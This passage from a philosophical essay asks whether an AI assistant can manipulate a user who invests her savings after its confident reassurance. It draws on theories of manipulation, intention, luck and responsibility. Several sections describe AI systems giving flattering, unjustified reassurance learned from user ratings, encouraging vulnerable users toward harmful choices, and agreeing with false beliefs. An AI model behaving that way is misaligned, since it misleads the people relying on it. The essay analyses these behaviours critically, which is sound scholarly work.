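The account may also class too many generative AI systems as manipulative, a risk Klenk admits. Suppose the assistant had told Mara the restaurant's likely rent and how often new restaurants fail, and that training had favoured such replies because users like detail. A good adviser might have told her the same things. But the assistant would have given this reply because users approved of ones like it, so it would seem to count as manipulation, just like the politician's good arguments. A defender could answer that users approve of detail because it helps them decide, so revealing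 reasons is part of why the assistant replies this way. Whether the assistant manipulates people would then depend on why earlier users approved, which a thumbs-up does not record.

Klenk suggests testing for indifference by comparing the method used with the one someone would have chosen if they aimed to reveal reasons. A developer could attempt something like this by training a second copy of the model on ratings from people who check each reply against the facts. If the second copy were much less reassuring to hesitant investors, that would be evidence that the original's reassurance had little to do with their reasons. The comparison would not settle how large the difference must be to count as manipulation.

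### Manipulation without a manipulator

Anne Barnhill defines manipulation as directly influencing someone's beliefs, desires or emotions so that they fall short of the ideals for beliefs, desires or emotions, in ways that are typically or probably not in that person's self-interest. She takes these ideals from the trickery account but drops its requirement of an attempt, so manipulation on her definition may be intentional or unintentional. This makes the definition easier to apply to a machine, but it also makes manipulation harder to separate from honest error. An accountant who carefully checks the books but makes an arithmetic error and tells Mara that the restaurant is sound also leaves her with a false belief that is bad for her, yet few people would say that he manipulated her.

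Allen Wood holds that manipulation does not require an intention, or even a manipulator. He also wants the word "manipulation" to describe objective facts about a situation, which can then support a moral judgment, rather than to mean something wrong by definition.

Automated A/B testing could produce manipulation that nobody intended. *Unravelling the Complexity of Manipulation Theories* (Cardiff University, 2024) describes a designer who wants only a "good" website but ends up with one that exploits its users, because that version won the test. Many people would call the website manipulative, although the designer never wanted to exploit anyone and the software only compared numbers.

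Dropping the intention requirement without replacing it makes the concept of manipulation very broad. A rainy afternoon might make Mara gloomy and lead her to turn down a good investment, but the weather has not manipulated her. Klenk can exclude the weather because rain does not have the function of affecting investors. Someone who agrees with Wood would need another way to exclude it.

### Hidden influence as a separate test

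Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum hold that manipulation is always hidden influence, so their test depends on what the target can notice. This distinguishes manipulation from rational persuasion and coercion, which usually happen in the open. It also explains some of the worry about online services, which may know a lot about users who know little about them.

Guilt trips and nagging are the standard objections. In an example of Barnhill's that Klenk discusses, Janice has booked a holiday in New York, which her father thinks is too dangerous. Over a weekend he repeatedly tells her that he and her mother will be sick with fear, knowing that this will make her feel guilty. She cancels the trip, though she may fully understand what he is doing.

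Some philosophers reply that a manipulator must hide the intention, even if not the influence. A teenager who nags his parents for a new phone is a counterexample, because he hides neither. Klenk adds the example of Zaire, an expert in targeted advertising who does not plan to have children. As her thirtieth birthday approaches, she sees more and more advertisements for baby products. She knows exactly why they appear and tries to ignore them, but she begins to doubt her decision.

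The test also implies that an act stops being manipulation once its target notices it. Suppose a car salesman tries to sell a more expensive model by asking a buyer what her colleagues would think if they saw her in it. On this test, he manipulates her if she doesn't realise that he is playing on her pride, but not if she does, although he does the same thing in both cases. Klenk objects that the test makes manipulation depend on the victim's alertness, and that it suggests victims are partly at fault for failing to prevent it. The test could also encourage governments to educate users instead of regulating the companies.

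Defenders could instead say that manipulation is attempted hidden influence. The salesman would then be manipulative whether or not the buyer noticed. But the definition would again require an intention, so it would no longer cover version B, where nobody tried to hide anything from Mara.

### Whether a language model can intend something

Version B might satisfy the stricter accounts if the assistant itself had an intention. Micah Carroll and his co-authors use a functional definition, under which the assistant would have an intention if we could understand it as planning its replies to serve some objective.

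Reassuring replies alone are not enough to establish intent in this sense. Suppose a user becomes more anxious whenever the assistant reassures her. A system that planned to raise her confidence would try something else, perhaps a detailed list of figures, while a system with a fixed habit of reassuring hesitant people would keep reassuring her. The story of version B fits either kind of system. Even the model that Williams and colleagues trained to encourage only vulnerable users may have learned a more selective habit, since a habit can depend on who is asking.

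One objection is that the definition is too permissive, because on a loose reading of "planning", a thermostat plans to keep a room warm. A stricter version could require evidence that the system represents possible outcomes and chooses between them. That would exclude the thermostat, but researchers would also have to find out what happens inside a model, because its written reasoning may not reflect the process that produced its reply.

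Even a good test for planning might not detect the relevant intention. A model could plan to raise Mara's confidence without planning to mislead her. On Noggle's 1996 account, a manipulator must try to give her a belief or emotion that the manipulator considers faulty. The model would therefore need some standard for how much confidence was justified, and it would have to aim to make Mara more confident than that standard allowed.

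Sven Nyholm, in Jongepier and Klenk's *The Philosophy of Online Manipulation* (2022), argues that a self-driving car may be an agent of a limited kind, because it gets from one place to another in a goal-directed and apparently intelligent way. But it can't act on moral reasons, and nobody can hold it morally responsible for failing to. If manipulativeness is a vice, as Baron thinks, a system needs more than functional planning to have it. This objection is weaker against Klenk's account, which does not depend on the influencer's character.

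### What to say about machines

People who think manipulation requires an intention can deny that machines manipulate anyone and say that machines are only tools people use to manipulate each other. That works when a fraudster uses a chatbot to write his messages. But in version B nobody was using the assistant to influence Mara's investments, so on this view no one and nothing manipulated her.

Others look only at the result. Nyholm discusses Amanda Sharkey and Noel Sharkey's view that a technology has deceived people if it leaves them with false ideas, whether or not it can intend anything. If we apply the same standard to people, the careful accountant's slip is a problem for this approach too.

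Pepp and her co-authors consider three options, one of which is to treat talk of manipulative machines as non-literal, like a driver's remark that her car refuses to start. This keeps a convenient way of speaking, but calling a machine manipulative would then be a weak basis for a complaint, just as nobody resents a car for refusing to start.

Nyholm prefers to say that technologies can relate to people in a manipulation-like way. He compares this with emotion. A social robot can show the facial expressions and behaviour of affection without feeling it. Similarly, it could mislead or pressure its owner, or play on the owner's needs, without having everything a human manipulator has.

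He also thinks it makes sense to say that humans and machines can manipulate people together. Even when a system operates by itself for a while, people designed it, monitor it, update it and decide whether to keep using it. Applied to version B, this view has the advantage of including the company. But such a team presumably manipulates people in pursuit of its human members' goals, and the humans here wanted good ratings. The original disagreement therefore remains, over whether wanting good ratings is close enough to wanting to influence Mara.

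Another option is to revise the concept. Pepp and her co-authors describe an approach that starts from the concept's purpose. If we mainly use "manipulation" to warn people about influence they should be wary of, it makes sense to include machines. If we use it to identify people who have done something wrong, including machines may cause confusion. We currently use the word for both purposes, so any revision is likely to make it less useful for one of them.

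The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also suggests that an algorithm could be manipulative because its designer did not take enough care to prevent it from interacting with users in manipulative ways, even if nobody designed it to do so. But we would already need to know which interactions are manipulative to know what the designer should have prevented. Also, if a careful company and a careless one happened to produce identical assistants, the same words could be manipulative when they came from the careless company's assistant but not when they came from the other. It might be simpler to treat the designer's lack of care as a reason to blame the designer, and to decide separately whether the influence was manipulative.

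### A concept without sharp borders

Shlomo Cohen thinks it is a mistake to look for a strict definition of manipulation. In a 2025 book, he argues that manipulation is a cluster concept, meaning that cases belong to it by resembling clear examples more or less closely. The relevant features include an intention to influence someone as if operating a mechanism, getting into the person's head, exploiting her psychological vulnerabilities, a lack of transparency and unwanted effects on her. No single feature is necessary, and no fixed set is sufficient.

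Version B has several of these features: the assistant's reply exploits Mara's hesitation, she can't see why it sounds so confident, and she would not have wanted the result. But no human intended to operate her like a mechanism. Version B would therefore be a less clear case than version C, though the lack of intention alone would not exclude it.

Cardiff University objects that theories listing several characteristics of manipulation leave unclear what the different cases have in common and make it difficult to write rules for designers. For example, a rule requiring transparency might conflict with one requiring designers to prevent harm. Cohen can answer the first objection because he thinks the image of operating a person like a mechanism is part of the concept of manipulation. His view is less helpful to a court or regulator that has to give a yes or no answer.

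### The accounts applied to Mara

The table assumes that the reassurance did sway Mara in version B, and that it came from the training pattern.

| Account | Version B: the assistant | Version C: the adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Noggle (1996) and Renzo | No, unless the assistant intends to lead Mara astray | Yes, if he means to distort her judgment |
| Baron | No, unless the assistant has an aim and can be reckless | Yes |
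| Manne | No, unless the assistant has an unconscious aim | Yes |
| Indifference account | Yes | Yes |
| Barnhill and Wood | Possible without any intention | Yes, if his influence makes her judgment faulty |
| Hidden influence | Yes, if unintended influence can count | Only if Mara could not easily see what he was doing |

Even in version C, whether the adviser manipulated Mara depends on some details. If he sincerely believed that the restaurant was safe and that she was worrying too much, he would not count as manipulating her under Noggle's 1996 account. He still would under the indifference account, because he chose his words to earn a commission and would have chosen them whether or not they helped her see her reasons. If he had told Mara about the commission and openly tried to change her mind, his influence might not count as hidden, so he might not meet that test for manipulation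 either.

### What depends on the word

Even if the strict accounts are right and nothing manipulated Mara in version B, she may still have been wronged. In his own chapter of the volume, Klenk distinguishes whether someone has acted manipulatively from whether another person's behaviour is manipulated. If Iago had turned out to be a cyborg, whatever was wrong with how Othello came to his belief would still have been wrong. Klenk proposes that behaviour is manipulated when an injustice explains it in the right way.

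The last condition excludes some injustices. In an example from David Enoch, a woman held captive in a cellar with a piano develops a passion for playing it. Her captivity is an injustice, but Klenk does not think her passion is manipulated, because she would have developed it in similar circumstances without the injustice. Mara would therefore have to show that she was entitled to something she didn't get, such as an honest statement that the assistant could not judge the restaurant, and that its absence explains her decision. She would not have to show anything about the assistant's intentions.

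Sophie Gibert argues that manipulation is never wrong simply because it is manipulation. When it is wrong, it infringes some other right. If she is correct, Mara's complaint doesn't depend on whether philosophers call her case manipulation, because it rests on that other right. Gibert's difficulty is finding such a right in every clearly wrongful case and showing that we have independent reasons to believe in it. When a chatbot tells a customer that a failed booking has gone through, a right not to be deceived explains the wrong. But a right not to receive unjustified reassurance sounds more like something invented to fit version B.

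Barnhill recommends identifying the feature of an influence that led people to call it manipulative, then asking whether that feature is a problem. In version B, the assistant recommended an investment it could not evaluate, and it sounded confident because confidence had pleased other hesitant people. Both facts matter to whether the company took enough care, as does what the company could have known or controlled, whether or not the influence is called manipulation.

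Mara can make one complaint only if the manipulation was intended. In version C, the adviser makes her deliberation serve his plan to earn a commission, which Renzo considers a way of treating her merely as a means. The company in version B had no plan that included Mara, so she can accuse it of carelessness but not of using her in this way. That may be why so many people feel that the adviser has done something worse, even though she loses the same amount of money in both cases.

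The word "manipulation" matters most when it appears in a rule. Cass Sunstein, who proposes a legal right against some forms of manipulation, doubts that anyone can define the everyday concept precisely. He thinks an approximate definition is enough if it picks out the forms governments should regulate. Lawmakers who agree with him could decide whether to cover cases like version B without first settling whether Joan manipulates her relatives.

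## Influence that works by luck rather than skill

In version A, the assistant's line about a family kitchen moves Mara only because of her childhood Sundays, which the assistant knew nothing about. Most people would probably call her unlucky and hesitate to say that anything manipulated her. But luck can also help someone who is trying to manipulate. A salesman may bungle his pitch and make the sale anyway, and a program may try a thousand messages blindly and keep the one that happened to work. It isn't obvious that all three cases should be judged the same way.

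### Mud on the pavement

In their chapter of Jongepier and Klenk's volume, Jessica Pepp, Rachel Sterken, Matthew McKeever and Eliot Michaelson describe a woman called Jane who has avoided cracks in the pavement since she learned a childhood rhyme about breaking her mother's back. One day she mistakes an unusually straight, thin streak of mud for a crack. The mud gives her a false belief, a pointless desire to step around it and some unwarranted fear. Barnhill defines manipulation only by an influence's effects on a person's beliefs, desires and emotions, so on that definition the mud seems to have manipulated Jane.

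The same problem arises with people, so pointing out that mud has no mind doesn't solve it. Daniel has recently left a destructive relationship built on heavy drinking. While shopping, he sees a stranger who looks like his former partner, and he feels intense longing and wants to buy alcohol. The stranger has a mind and has influenced Daniel for the worse, but she hasn't manipulated him.

To exclude both cases, Pepp and her co-authors propose the tendency condition. X and Y can be any two entities, such as people, animals, institutions or machines. When a behaviour or feature of X influences Y in a certain way, this is manipulation only if the behaviour or feature occurs in X partly because it tends to influence Y, or others relevantly like Y, in that way.

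The mud is straight and thin because of how it fell, not because of Jane's superstition. The stranger would have had the same face if Daniel had never been born. Both are examples of chance influence, in which the effect on the person does not help explain why the thing that influenced them occurred.

Facebook's advertising algorithm, by contrast, weighs how likely a user is to engage with an advertisement, how much the advertiser has bid and how much Facebook will earn if they do. When it shows someone an advertisement for shoes she can't afford, it does so partly because the advertisement is likely to make her click by affecting what she wants. The algorithm therefore meets the condition even if it has no intentions.

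The word "partly" allows for other explanations as well. Neal, a character in a David Foster Wallace story whom Manne discusses, tries hard not to be manipulative and can't seem to help it. He needs other people to see him in certain ways, and he keeps behaving in ways that produce those impressions. The condition can also cover institutions. Pepp and her co-authors suggest that advertising is full of endlessly repeated jingles partly because jingles get people to buy things on a whim. They admit that this account is vastly simplified, but they think that if nothing like it were true, it would be much less plausible to say that advertising as an institution manipulates people.

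An influence can meet the condition without being manipulative. A road sign warning of ice exists because it tends to make drivers slow down, but it doesn't manipulate them. The condition has to be combined with an account of which influences are manipulative, such as Barnhill's.

### Accepting that mud can manipulate

Someone could also accept that the mud manipulates Jane and that the stranger manipulates Daniel. If manipulation is a certain kind of damage to a person's thinking, the source of the damage shouldn't matter. Jane is as mistaken and as frightened as she would be if a prankster had painted a crack on the pavement.

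Pepp and her co-authors reject this option because calling mud manipulative seems clearly figurative to them. This argument appeals to how people use the word, so it won't persuade anyone who thinks we should use it differently. A more practical argument is that a prankster who paints cracks because they frighten people will probably paint more, and will probably stop if people stop being frightened, whereas Jane's fear won't produce any more mud. The condition therefore picks out influences that tend to recur because they work, and a word for those is useful.

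In *Types of Social Influence and Manipulation Without Intention* (Cardiff University, 2024), Klenk also sets aside merely accidental influence. He does so because goal-directed influence seems at first sight to matter more ethically than influence without a goal, as he explains in a later Cardiff University post on the indifference account. This is a good reason to study goal-directed influence first, but it doesn't prove that accidental influence is never manipulation.

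### A plan that works by accident

In the cases of Jane and Daniel, nobody was aiming at anything. Luck is harder to deal with when someone aims at an effect and gets it in a way he didn't plan. Klenk asks whether a person can "accidentally" manipulate someone, and complains that Noggle's trickery account gives no answer. The best tools for answering come from work on action and knowledge that isn't about manipulation, so what follows extends that work to manipulation.

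The philosopher Donald Davidson described a climber who is holding another man on a rope. He wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and he realises that loosening his grip would achieve this. The thought unnerves him so much that his grip loosens. His desire and belief caused what he wanted, yet he didn't drop the other man intentionally. Philosophers call this a deviant causal chain. The chain can also go wrong after the person has acted. In another of Davidson's examples, a man shoots at his victim and misses, but the noise stampedes a herd of wild pigs, which trample the victim to death. Davidson doubted that anyone could spell out in general what the right kind of chain is.

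A distinction that Ernest Sosa developed to explain knowledge helps describe what is missing when influence works by luck. An archer's shot is successful if it hits the target and competent if it comes from her skill. It may also succeed because of her skill. Suppose a skilled archer shoots well, a gust of wind blows the arrow off course, and a second blows it back. The shot is both competent and successful, but its success isn't due to her skill.

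Suppose the adviser in version C plans to hurry Mara by telling her that other investors are about to take her place. He forgets what he was saying, contradicts himself about how many investors there are, and apologises for being hopeless at selling. Mara decides that anyone so clumsy must be honest, and she invests.

He wanted Mara to invest and his attempt caused her to, but by a route like the one in the wild pigs example. In Sosa's terms, he succeeded without competence. If he had faked his clumsiness because he knew it disarms people, he would have succeeded through competence, although she would have heard the same words and drawn the same conclusion.

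It seems most natural to say that the bungling adviser tried to manipulate Mara, failed, and got his commission anyway. The tendency condition supports this, because he stumbled over his words out of confusion, not because of how stumbling affects listeners. His clumsiness therefore influenced Mara in much the same way as the stranger's face influenced Daniel. If the adviser were only pretending to be clumsy, the effect on listeners would explain his behaviour.

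Luck in getting an opportunity is less important. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Luck* describes an example from Jennifer Lackey in which a mouse chews through the wires of a demolition system. The current comes back by accident just in time, and the worker who designed the system presses the button and brings down the warehouse. Lackey thinks the explosion was both lucky and under the worker's control. E. J. Coffman and Neil Levy reply that being lucky to have a chance to do something doesn't make doing it a matter of luck. Coffman's example is a lifeguard who arrives at work very early by accident and sees someone drowning. She is lucky to be there, but if she is good at her job, the rescue isn't luck. By the same reasoning, an adviser who happens to meet Mara on the day she feels most unsure is lucky in his timing, but if his sales talk works as planned, he has still manipulated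 her.

### Trying to manipulate and succeeding

The verdict on the bungling adviser depends on the difference between acting manipulatively and manipulating someone. *On Leaving Well Enough Alone*, a philosophical paper about well-meant meddling, makes this distinction explicit. "Manipulative behaviour" includes failed attempts, whereas "Bob manipulated Jane" implies that Bob succeeded. The paper also holds that manipulative behaviour must be intentional, though the person need not have thought it through or be fully aware of what he is doing.

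Writers on manipulation differ, sometimes without saying so, on whether it has to succeed. Noggle's 1996 paper, *Manipulative Actions*, defines manipulative action as an attempt. A footnote adds that the manipulator is strictly trying to move the other person further from the ideals than she already is, since few of us have ideal beliefs or emotions to begin with. Werner (2024), in *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation*, restates Noggle's view so that the manipulator actually influences the other person's attitudes. An adviser whose patter has no effect on Mara has acted manipulatively in Noggle's sense, but he hasn't manipulated her in Werner's. Cohen (2025), in *An Elusive Concept*, quotes another definition that requires someone to be "intentionally and successfully influencing" the target, though he himself starts from the idea that manipulations are actions aimed at influencing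 people.

The success sense fits Mara's complaint because she says that something got her to invest, and an attempt that had no effect on her wouldn't explain her loss. Something like the attempt sense is more useful to a regulator testing a chatbot before release, who needs to know how it behaves before anyone is hurt. Applying that sense to a machine without intentions requires a substitute for trying, and a tendency to influence people is an obvious candidate.

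None of these definitions requires skill, and neither do Baron's, Barnhill's or Klenk's. A child can manipulate a parent clumsily. Moti Gorin's definition comes closest to mentioning skill, because one of its four alternative criteria concerns reliability. As Cohen explains it, a manipulator may use means of influence that "do not reliably track reasons", such as background music or a powerful default setting. This criterion concerns whether the influence tracks the target's reasons, so someone who chooses the music badly and influences hardly anyone would be using equally unreliable means in Gorin's sense.

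Luck can also affect whether the target gets good reasons. Another of Gorin's criteria covers a person who believes the target has good reason to do something but isn't motivated by that reason. If the adviser in version C thinks the restaurant is a good investment but only wants his commission, Gorin counts him as a manipulator even if everything he tells Mara is true. She hears the truth only because it happens to serve his interests.

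### Whether blind trial is a kind of skill

Software that tries out messages at random and keeps the ones that work seems both lucky and skilful. Each message may be a guess, but the software as a whole may get better at influencing people.

One reason to call this luck is that nothing in the process understands why a message works. Someone who knows that hesitant people want permission to stop worrying can adapt when the usual words fail, while a program that has only kept a successful sentence has to run more tests. But many human skills were also learned by trial and error. A market trader may have found over the years that a certain patter sells fruit, without being able to say why. It would be strange to call her sales lucky, because she can count on the patter to work tomorrow.

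Sosa roughly treats competence as the ability to succeed reliably in suitable conditions. On that view, blind selection can produce competence. It may belong to the process that finds the messages, or to a model that has learned from the results, even though no single message was a skilful choice. Such competence satisfies the tendency condition without amounting to an intention, provided that the messages really do tend to move people, and a message that won only one test may not.

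### A thousand messages

Suppose a company writes 1,000 versions of a message that urges people to upgrade to a paid subscription and shows each version to a different group of 500 people. Every version in fact sways 2% of its readers, which is 10 people in 500 on average. Some versions will do better by chance. The number of people swayed has a standard deviation of

√(500 × 0.02 × 0.98) ≈ 3.1

and the highest of 1,000 such numbers will usually be around 21 or 22. The winning message will therefore appear to sway slightly more than 4% of readers, and the company may think it has found a message twice as good as the rest. If it shows the winner to 500 new people, it should expect to sway about 10 of them again.

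If one version really sways 8% of readers, it will almost certainly win the first test, and it will keep its advantage in the second.

| Message | True rate | Likely result in the first test | Likely result with 500 new people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 1,000 ordinary messages | 2% | 21 or 22 people (about 4%) | 10 people (2%) |
| Unusually effective message | 8% | 40 people (8%) | 40 people (8%) |

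The results for the 8% message will vary too, but in about 19 tests out of 20 it will sway between 28 and 52 people.

Repeating the test works because a message that succeeds by luck is unlikely to succeed again. If all thousand messages are ordinary, about three will still sway 20 people or more in the first test. The probability that at least one of those three will do so again is about 1 in 100.

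We learn far less from one conversation. Suppose we know that one message in the thousand has a true rate of 8% and the others have a rate of 2%. We pick a message at random, show it to one person, and it sways her. This is four times as likely with the better message, so the probability that we picked that message rises, but only from 0.1% to about 0.4%.

Rachel McKinnon makes a similar point about luck in general, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy. She thinks we can detect luck over a series of performances by comparing actual results with expected ones, but can't tell whether any single performance was lucky. If a basketball player who normally makes 90 out of 100 free throws makes 95, we can attribute the extra five to luck, but we can't tell which five they were. On her view, even a company that knew its messages' true success rates couldn't tell which of its successes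 were lucky.

Something can also be almost certain to happen and still be a matter of luck. The same encyclopedia gives the example of the most wanted person in the galaxy, who fights so well that each attempt on her life will probably fail. Billions of mercenaries are after her, so at least one attempt will very likely succeed, but if it succeeds by a fluke, she has still had bad luck. In the company's test, some ordinary message was almost certain to look much better than average, but which one did was a matter of luck.

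The lucky winner is a puzzle for the tendency condition. The company kept the message because it swayed 21 people, so its past effects explain why later users see it. But it has no stronger tendency to sway people than the 999 messages the company threw away, so that tendency can't explain why the company kept this message and not the others. One solution is to apply the condition to the company's whole practice of showing users whatever seems to sway them. That practice exists because it tends to sway people, even though it occasionally keeps a message with no real advantage. Retesting also makes the puzzle less important, because lucky winners tend to drop out while messages with a real advantage remain. Training over many rounds can have the same effect.

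### The kitchen and the reassurance

The tendency condition covers Mara even though she was not one of the hesitant users whose ratings made reassurance common in version B. The condition includes others "relevantly like" the person influenced, and she resembles those earlier users in being unsure and wanting someone to settle the question. It is unclear how close the resemblance has to be. If nearly all of the earlier users had been choosing holidays, someone might deny that they were relevantly like a woman risking her savings.

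Mara's conversation alone can't show that the assistant has this tendency. Researchers could test for it by giving the assistant many similar conversations in which the user sounds either hesitant or decided, and comparing how often it reassures each group. To check whether the ratings caused the tendency, they would also need to test a version of the model from before the ratings were used. If the pattern held up across repeated samples, it would be very hard to attribute to luck.

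Version A looks like chance influence, because Mara's memories played no part in producing the line about the kitchen. A chatbot with millions of users will almost certainly touch on somebody's private memories, so accidents of this kind are predictable. But the fact that someone would be moved doesn't explain why the assistant wrote the line, so the tendency condition still excludes Version A.

The answer is less clear if we describe the line more generally. A reference to a family kitchen on a Sunday has almost no tendency to make people invest, but the line is also a homely image, and such images may relax hesitant readers and earn good ratings. If training had made homely images more common for that reason, version A would look much more like version B. Epistemologists have a similar difficulty when they ask whether a belief came from a reliable process, because one belief can be an example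 of many processes, some reliable and others not. The tendency condition has no rule for choosing the right level of description. The best evidence would again come from comparing how often the assistant uses homely images with hesitant and decided users, before and after training.

Suppose the comparison showed that homely images had spread because they relax people. The line about the kitchen would still have affected Mara in an unusual way, by reminding her of her grandmother. The tendency would explain why the assistant wrote the line, but not why it worked on her. This is a deviant causal chain with training in place of a plan. Davidson's examples suggest adding a requirement to the tendency condition that the behaviour must influence the person in roughly the way that explains why it occurs. With that addition, the line would still be chance influence in version A, even if homely images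 in general were not.

### Effects that nobody selected

An effect can be perfectly regular without helping to explain why its cause is there. The philosopher of biology Elliott Sober illustrated this with a toy that sorts balls by size. Only the smallest balls fall through to the bottom, and they all happen to be green, so the toy reliably selects green balls as a by-product of selecting small ones.

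Something like this may have happened with Ibrahim and colleagues' warm models, which came to agree more often with users' false beliefs although nobody had rewarded them for agreeing. If a company kept such a model because customers liked its warmth, the false agreement might mislead customers every day without being part of why the company kept the model. The tendency condition would then exclude this agreement, as it excludes the mud.

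That may seem too generous to the company, since a customer who reads the false agreement is misled either way. But it seems better to keep the condition than to require only that the influence be systematic, because some systematic harms aren't manipulation. For example, a hospital corridor may make most visitors anxious, and some of them may sign forms too quickly as a result. The effect is systematic, but nobody is manipulated if the architect only wanted a short route to the wards.

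Cohen also describes two people on a bad date who discuss abstract ideas to avoid an awkward silence. Neither is careful about the arguments, and both go home with a few new beliefs based on bad reasons. Cohen says that neither has manipulated the other, because being swayed by some bad reasons is an implicitly acceptable side effect of a conversation they are both trying to keep going. But the example gives only limited support to a chatbot company, because Mara asked for an opinion about her savings and hadn't agreed to accept bad reasons for the sake of a pleasant chat.

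The bad investments in Version B may also be a by-product. Users rated the assistant's replies as they read them, usually long before anyone could know whether the advice was good. Reassurance spread because it made people feel better about their decisions, and it might have spread just as quickly if none of them had invested. In that case, its tendency to produce bad investments doesn't explain the assistant's behaviour. In the simulation by Williams and colleagues, by contrast, the harmful choice itself led to higher ratings, which helps explain why the model encouraged it.

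This objection assumes that the tendency condition applies to the final harm, but manipulation can occur earlier, in the change to someone's confidence before she acts on it. In version B, the calming effect on hesitant people explains the reassurance, and Mara was calmed. Under the condition, we can therefore say that the assistant manipulated her into feeling sure, and that the investment and the loss followed from that feeling.

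Training rewarded the assistant for making people confident, whether or not they had good reason to be. A stricter requirement, that the assistant's behaviour be explained by its tendency to make people *wrongly* confident, would exclude far too much. Facebook's algorithm favours clicks whether or not the user has good reason to click, yet Pepp and her co-authors present it as one of their main examples of a system that meets the condition. The stricter requirement would also exclude many human manipulators. Klenk discusses a cafeteria manager who places healthy food where students are most likely to take it. The manager wants them to eat more salad and has no wish for them to choose on poor grounds. Klenk still considers this manipulation, and treats any damage to the students' reasoning as a side effect.

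## How hidden influence changes a user's responsibility

If the assistant manipulated Mara into feeling sure in version B, her decision to invest may seem less her own. Philosophers have mostly tested this idea on a far more extreme kind of influence, in which someone rebuilds another person's mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this global manipulation, to distinguish it from everyday flattery and guilt trips. The extreme cases are useful here because philosophers have also asked how responsible the victim is when nobody is behind the influence.

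### Plum, Ernie and the manipulation argument

The cases come from the debate about free will. In a deterministic world, the past and the laws of nature allow only one future. Compatibilists think people could be morally responsible in such a world, and incompatibilists disagree. Derk Pereboom's argument for incompatibilism starts with a man who seems not to be responsible and extends that judgment in small steps to everyone else in a deterministic world.

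1. Neuroscientists can change Professor Plum's brain states by remote control. Just before he thinks about his situation, they press a button that makes his reasoning strongly egoistic, knowing that he will then decide to kill White. He would not have killed White otherwise.
2. Neuroscientists program Plum in advance, so that his own egoistic reasoning later leads him to kill White as they intended.
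3. Plum grows up in an egoistic society, which instils the same tendencies in him.
4. Plum acquires the same tendencies in an ordinary deterministic world, where nobody manipulates him, and kills White.

In every case, Plum responds to reasons and acts on desires that he endorses. If he isn't responsible in the first case, and no two neighbouring cases differ in a way that affects his responsibility, he isn't responsible in the fourth either. If determinism is true, the rest of us are in the same position as Plum in the fourth case.

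In Alfred Mele's zygote case, all the manipulation happens at the start of a life. The goddess Diana wants a certain event to happen in thirty years. She knows the laws of nature and the complete state of the universe, so she can work out which zygote to create in a woman to bring it about. The zygote grows into Ernie, whose action causes the event without Diana ever interfering with his mind.

De Marco and Cyr's survey of the debate, *Manipulation Cases in Free Will and Moral Responsibility, Part 1*, gives the manipulation argument two premises. The first is that the manipulated person is not responsible, and the second is that he doesn't differ in any relevant way from an ordinary person in a deterministic world. Most writers see the second premise as the main threat to compatibilism, but Matheson (2018), in *The Threat from Manipulation Arguments*, thinks the threat comes from the cases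 themselves. If a manipulated person meets all the conditions that compatibilists set for responsibility and still isn't responsible, those conditions are wrong, whether or not the second premise is true.

### Two ways to answer

A compatibilist can accept that Plum is responsible, which philosophers call the hard-line reply. Harry Frankfurt held that the origin of a person's motives makes no difference to how freely he acts on them. Michael McKenna reverses Pereboom's argument by starting from the fourth case. He argues that an open-minded person has no decisive reason to deny that the fourth Plum is responsible, and that if the cases don't differ, she should be equally undecided about the first. McKenna also points to new parents and religious converts, whose values may change radically in ways they neither foresee nor control. We don't usually excuse them for what they do afterwards.

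Other hard-liners say that Plum is responsible but less blameworthy. Montminy and Tinney, whom De Marco and Cyr discuss, argue that the first Plum finds it harder than most people to do the right thing. He would refrain from killing in only a small proportion of slightly different situations where he could gain by it.

Defenders of the soft-line reply agree that Plum isn't responsible and look for a relevant difference between him and ordinary people. On manipulator-focused views, the difference is how his action relates to the manipulator. On bypassing views, the difference is that something changed the attitudes he acted on without engaging his capacities to assess, endorse or revise his values.

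The choice between these two views matters for version B, where nobody intended to influence the user. If victims are excused because someone manipulated them, she has no such excuse. If they are excused because of what happened to their minds, she might have one. Cases where a natural accident causes the same change are a problem for manipulator-focused views, and Ernie's case is a problem for bypassing views, since Diana finishes her work before he has any capacities to bypass.

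### Reasons-responsiveness and ownership

The best-known compatibilist test of control comes from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's *Responsibility and Control* (1998). An action passes if the mechanism that produced it responds to reasons and is the person's own. "Mechanism" means the way the person came to act, such as deliberation, habit or an overwhelming craving.

To apply the first half of the test, we keep the mechanism fixed and imagine different reasons. A person using that mechanism must recognise reasons, including some moral ones, in a pattern that makes sense. Someone would fail if they would refuse to invest in a restaurant that owed $5,000 in rent but would happily invest if it owed $50,000. The person must also be able to act on reasons, but Fischer and Ravizza require only one possible situation in which the person has sufficient reason to do something else and does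 it for that reason.

The second half of the test concerns the person's history. Children learn as they grow up that their choices affect the world and that other people may fairly praise or blame them for what they do. A person who comes to see herself this way, on good evidence, makes her ordinary deliberation her own. She hasn't done this for a process that neuroscientists secretly install, so the first Plum can fail the test even if that process responds to reasons.

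Mara probably passes in all three versions. If her friend had mentioned six months of unpaid rent, she would presumably have kept her money even after reading the assistant's reply. She also decided by taking advice and thinking about it, which is how she has made decisions all her life.

But the test only checks whether she meets a threshold, so it doesn't account for the reply making her less likely to look for reasons against investing. It also covers only control. As De Marco and Cyr point out, writers on manipulation cases usually assume the knowledge condition is met and ask whether the victim acted freely. That leaves out much of what matters with chatbots, which mostly influence people by changing what they believe.

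### A machine that nobody designed

De Marco and Cyr describe a gentle woman called Natalie. While she sleeps, an electromagnetic storm gives her the values of a killer. She wakes up, thinks it over and kills her neighbour. If Natalie isn't responsible, the reason can't be that someone manipulated her, and anger at a manipulator can't have distracted us.

Xiaofei Liu (2022) uses a similar case to defend manipulator-focused views. Plum grows up surrounded by random radio signals from a machine that nobody designed or controls. The signals shape his character and values and prompt him to think in particular ways. By coincidence, they leave him reasoning like an ordinary person, and under their influence he plans to kill White and does so. Liu thinks this Plum is as responsible as anyone in a deterministic world, since the random signals are like the other causes that shape everybody.

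Liu then poses a dilemma for defenders of bypassing views. If they excuse Plum, they must excuse everyone in a deterministic world and so give up compatibilism. If they hold him responsible, they must also hold him responsible when a manipulator sends exactly the same signals, which most people find hard to accept. On Liu's view, then, Plum has no excuse when there is no manipulator. Applied to chatbots, this view would mean that Mara might have some excuse in version C but not in version B.

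De Marco (2022), in *Manipulation, machine induction, and bypassing*, replies that the story leaves out how much the signals change. He separates two versions.

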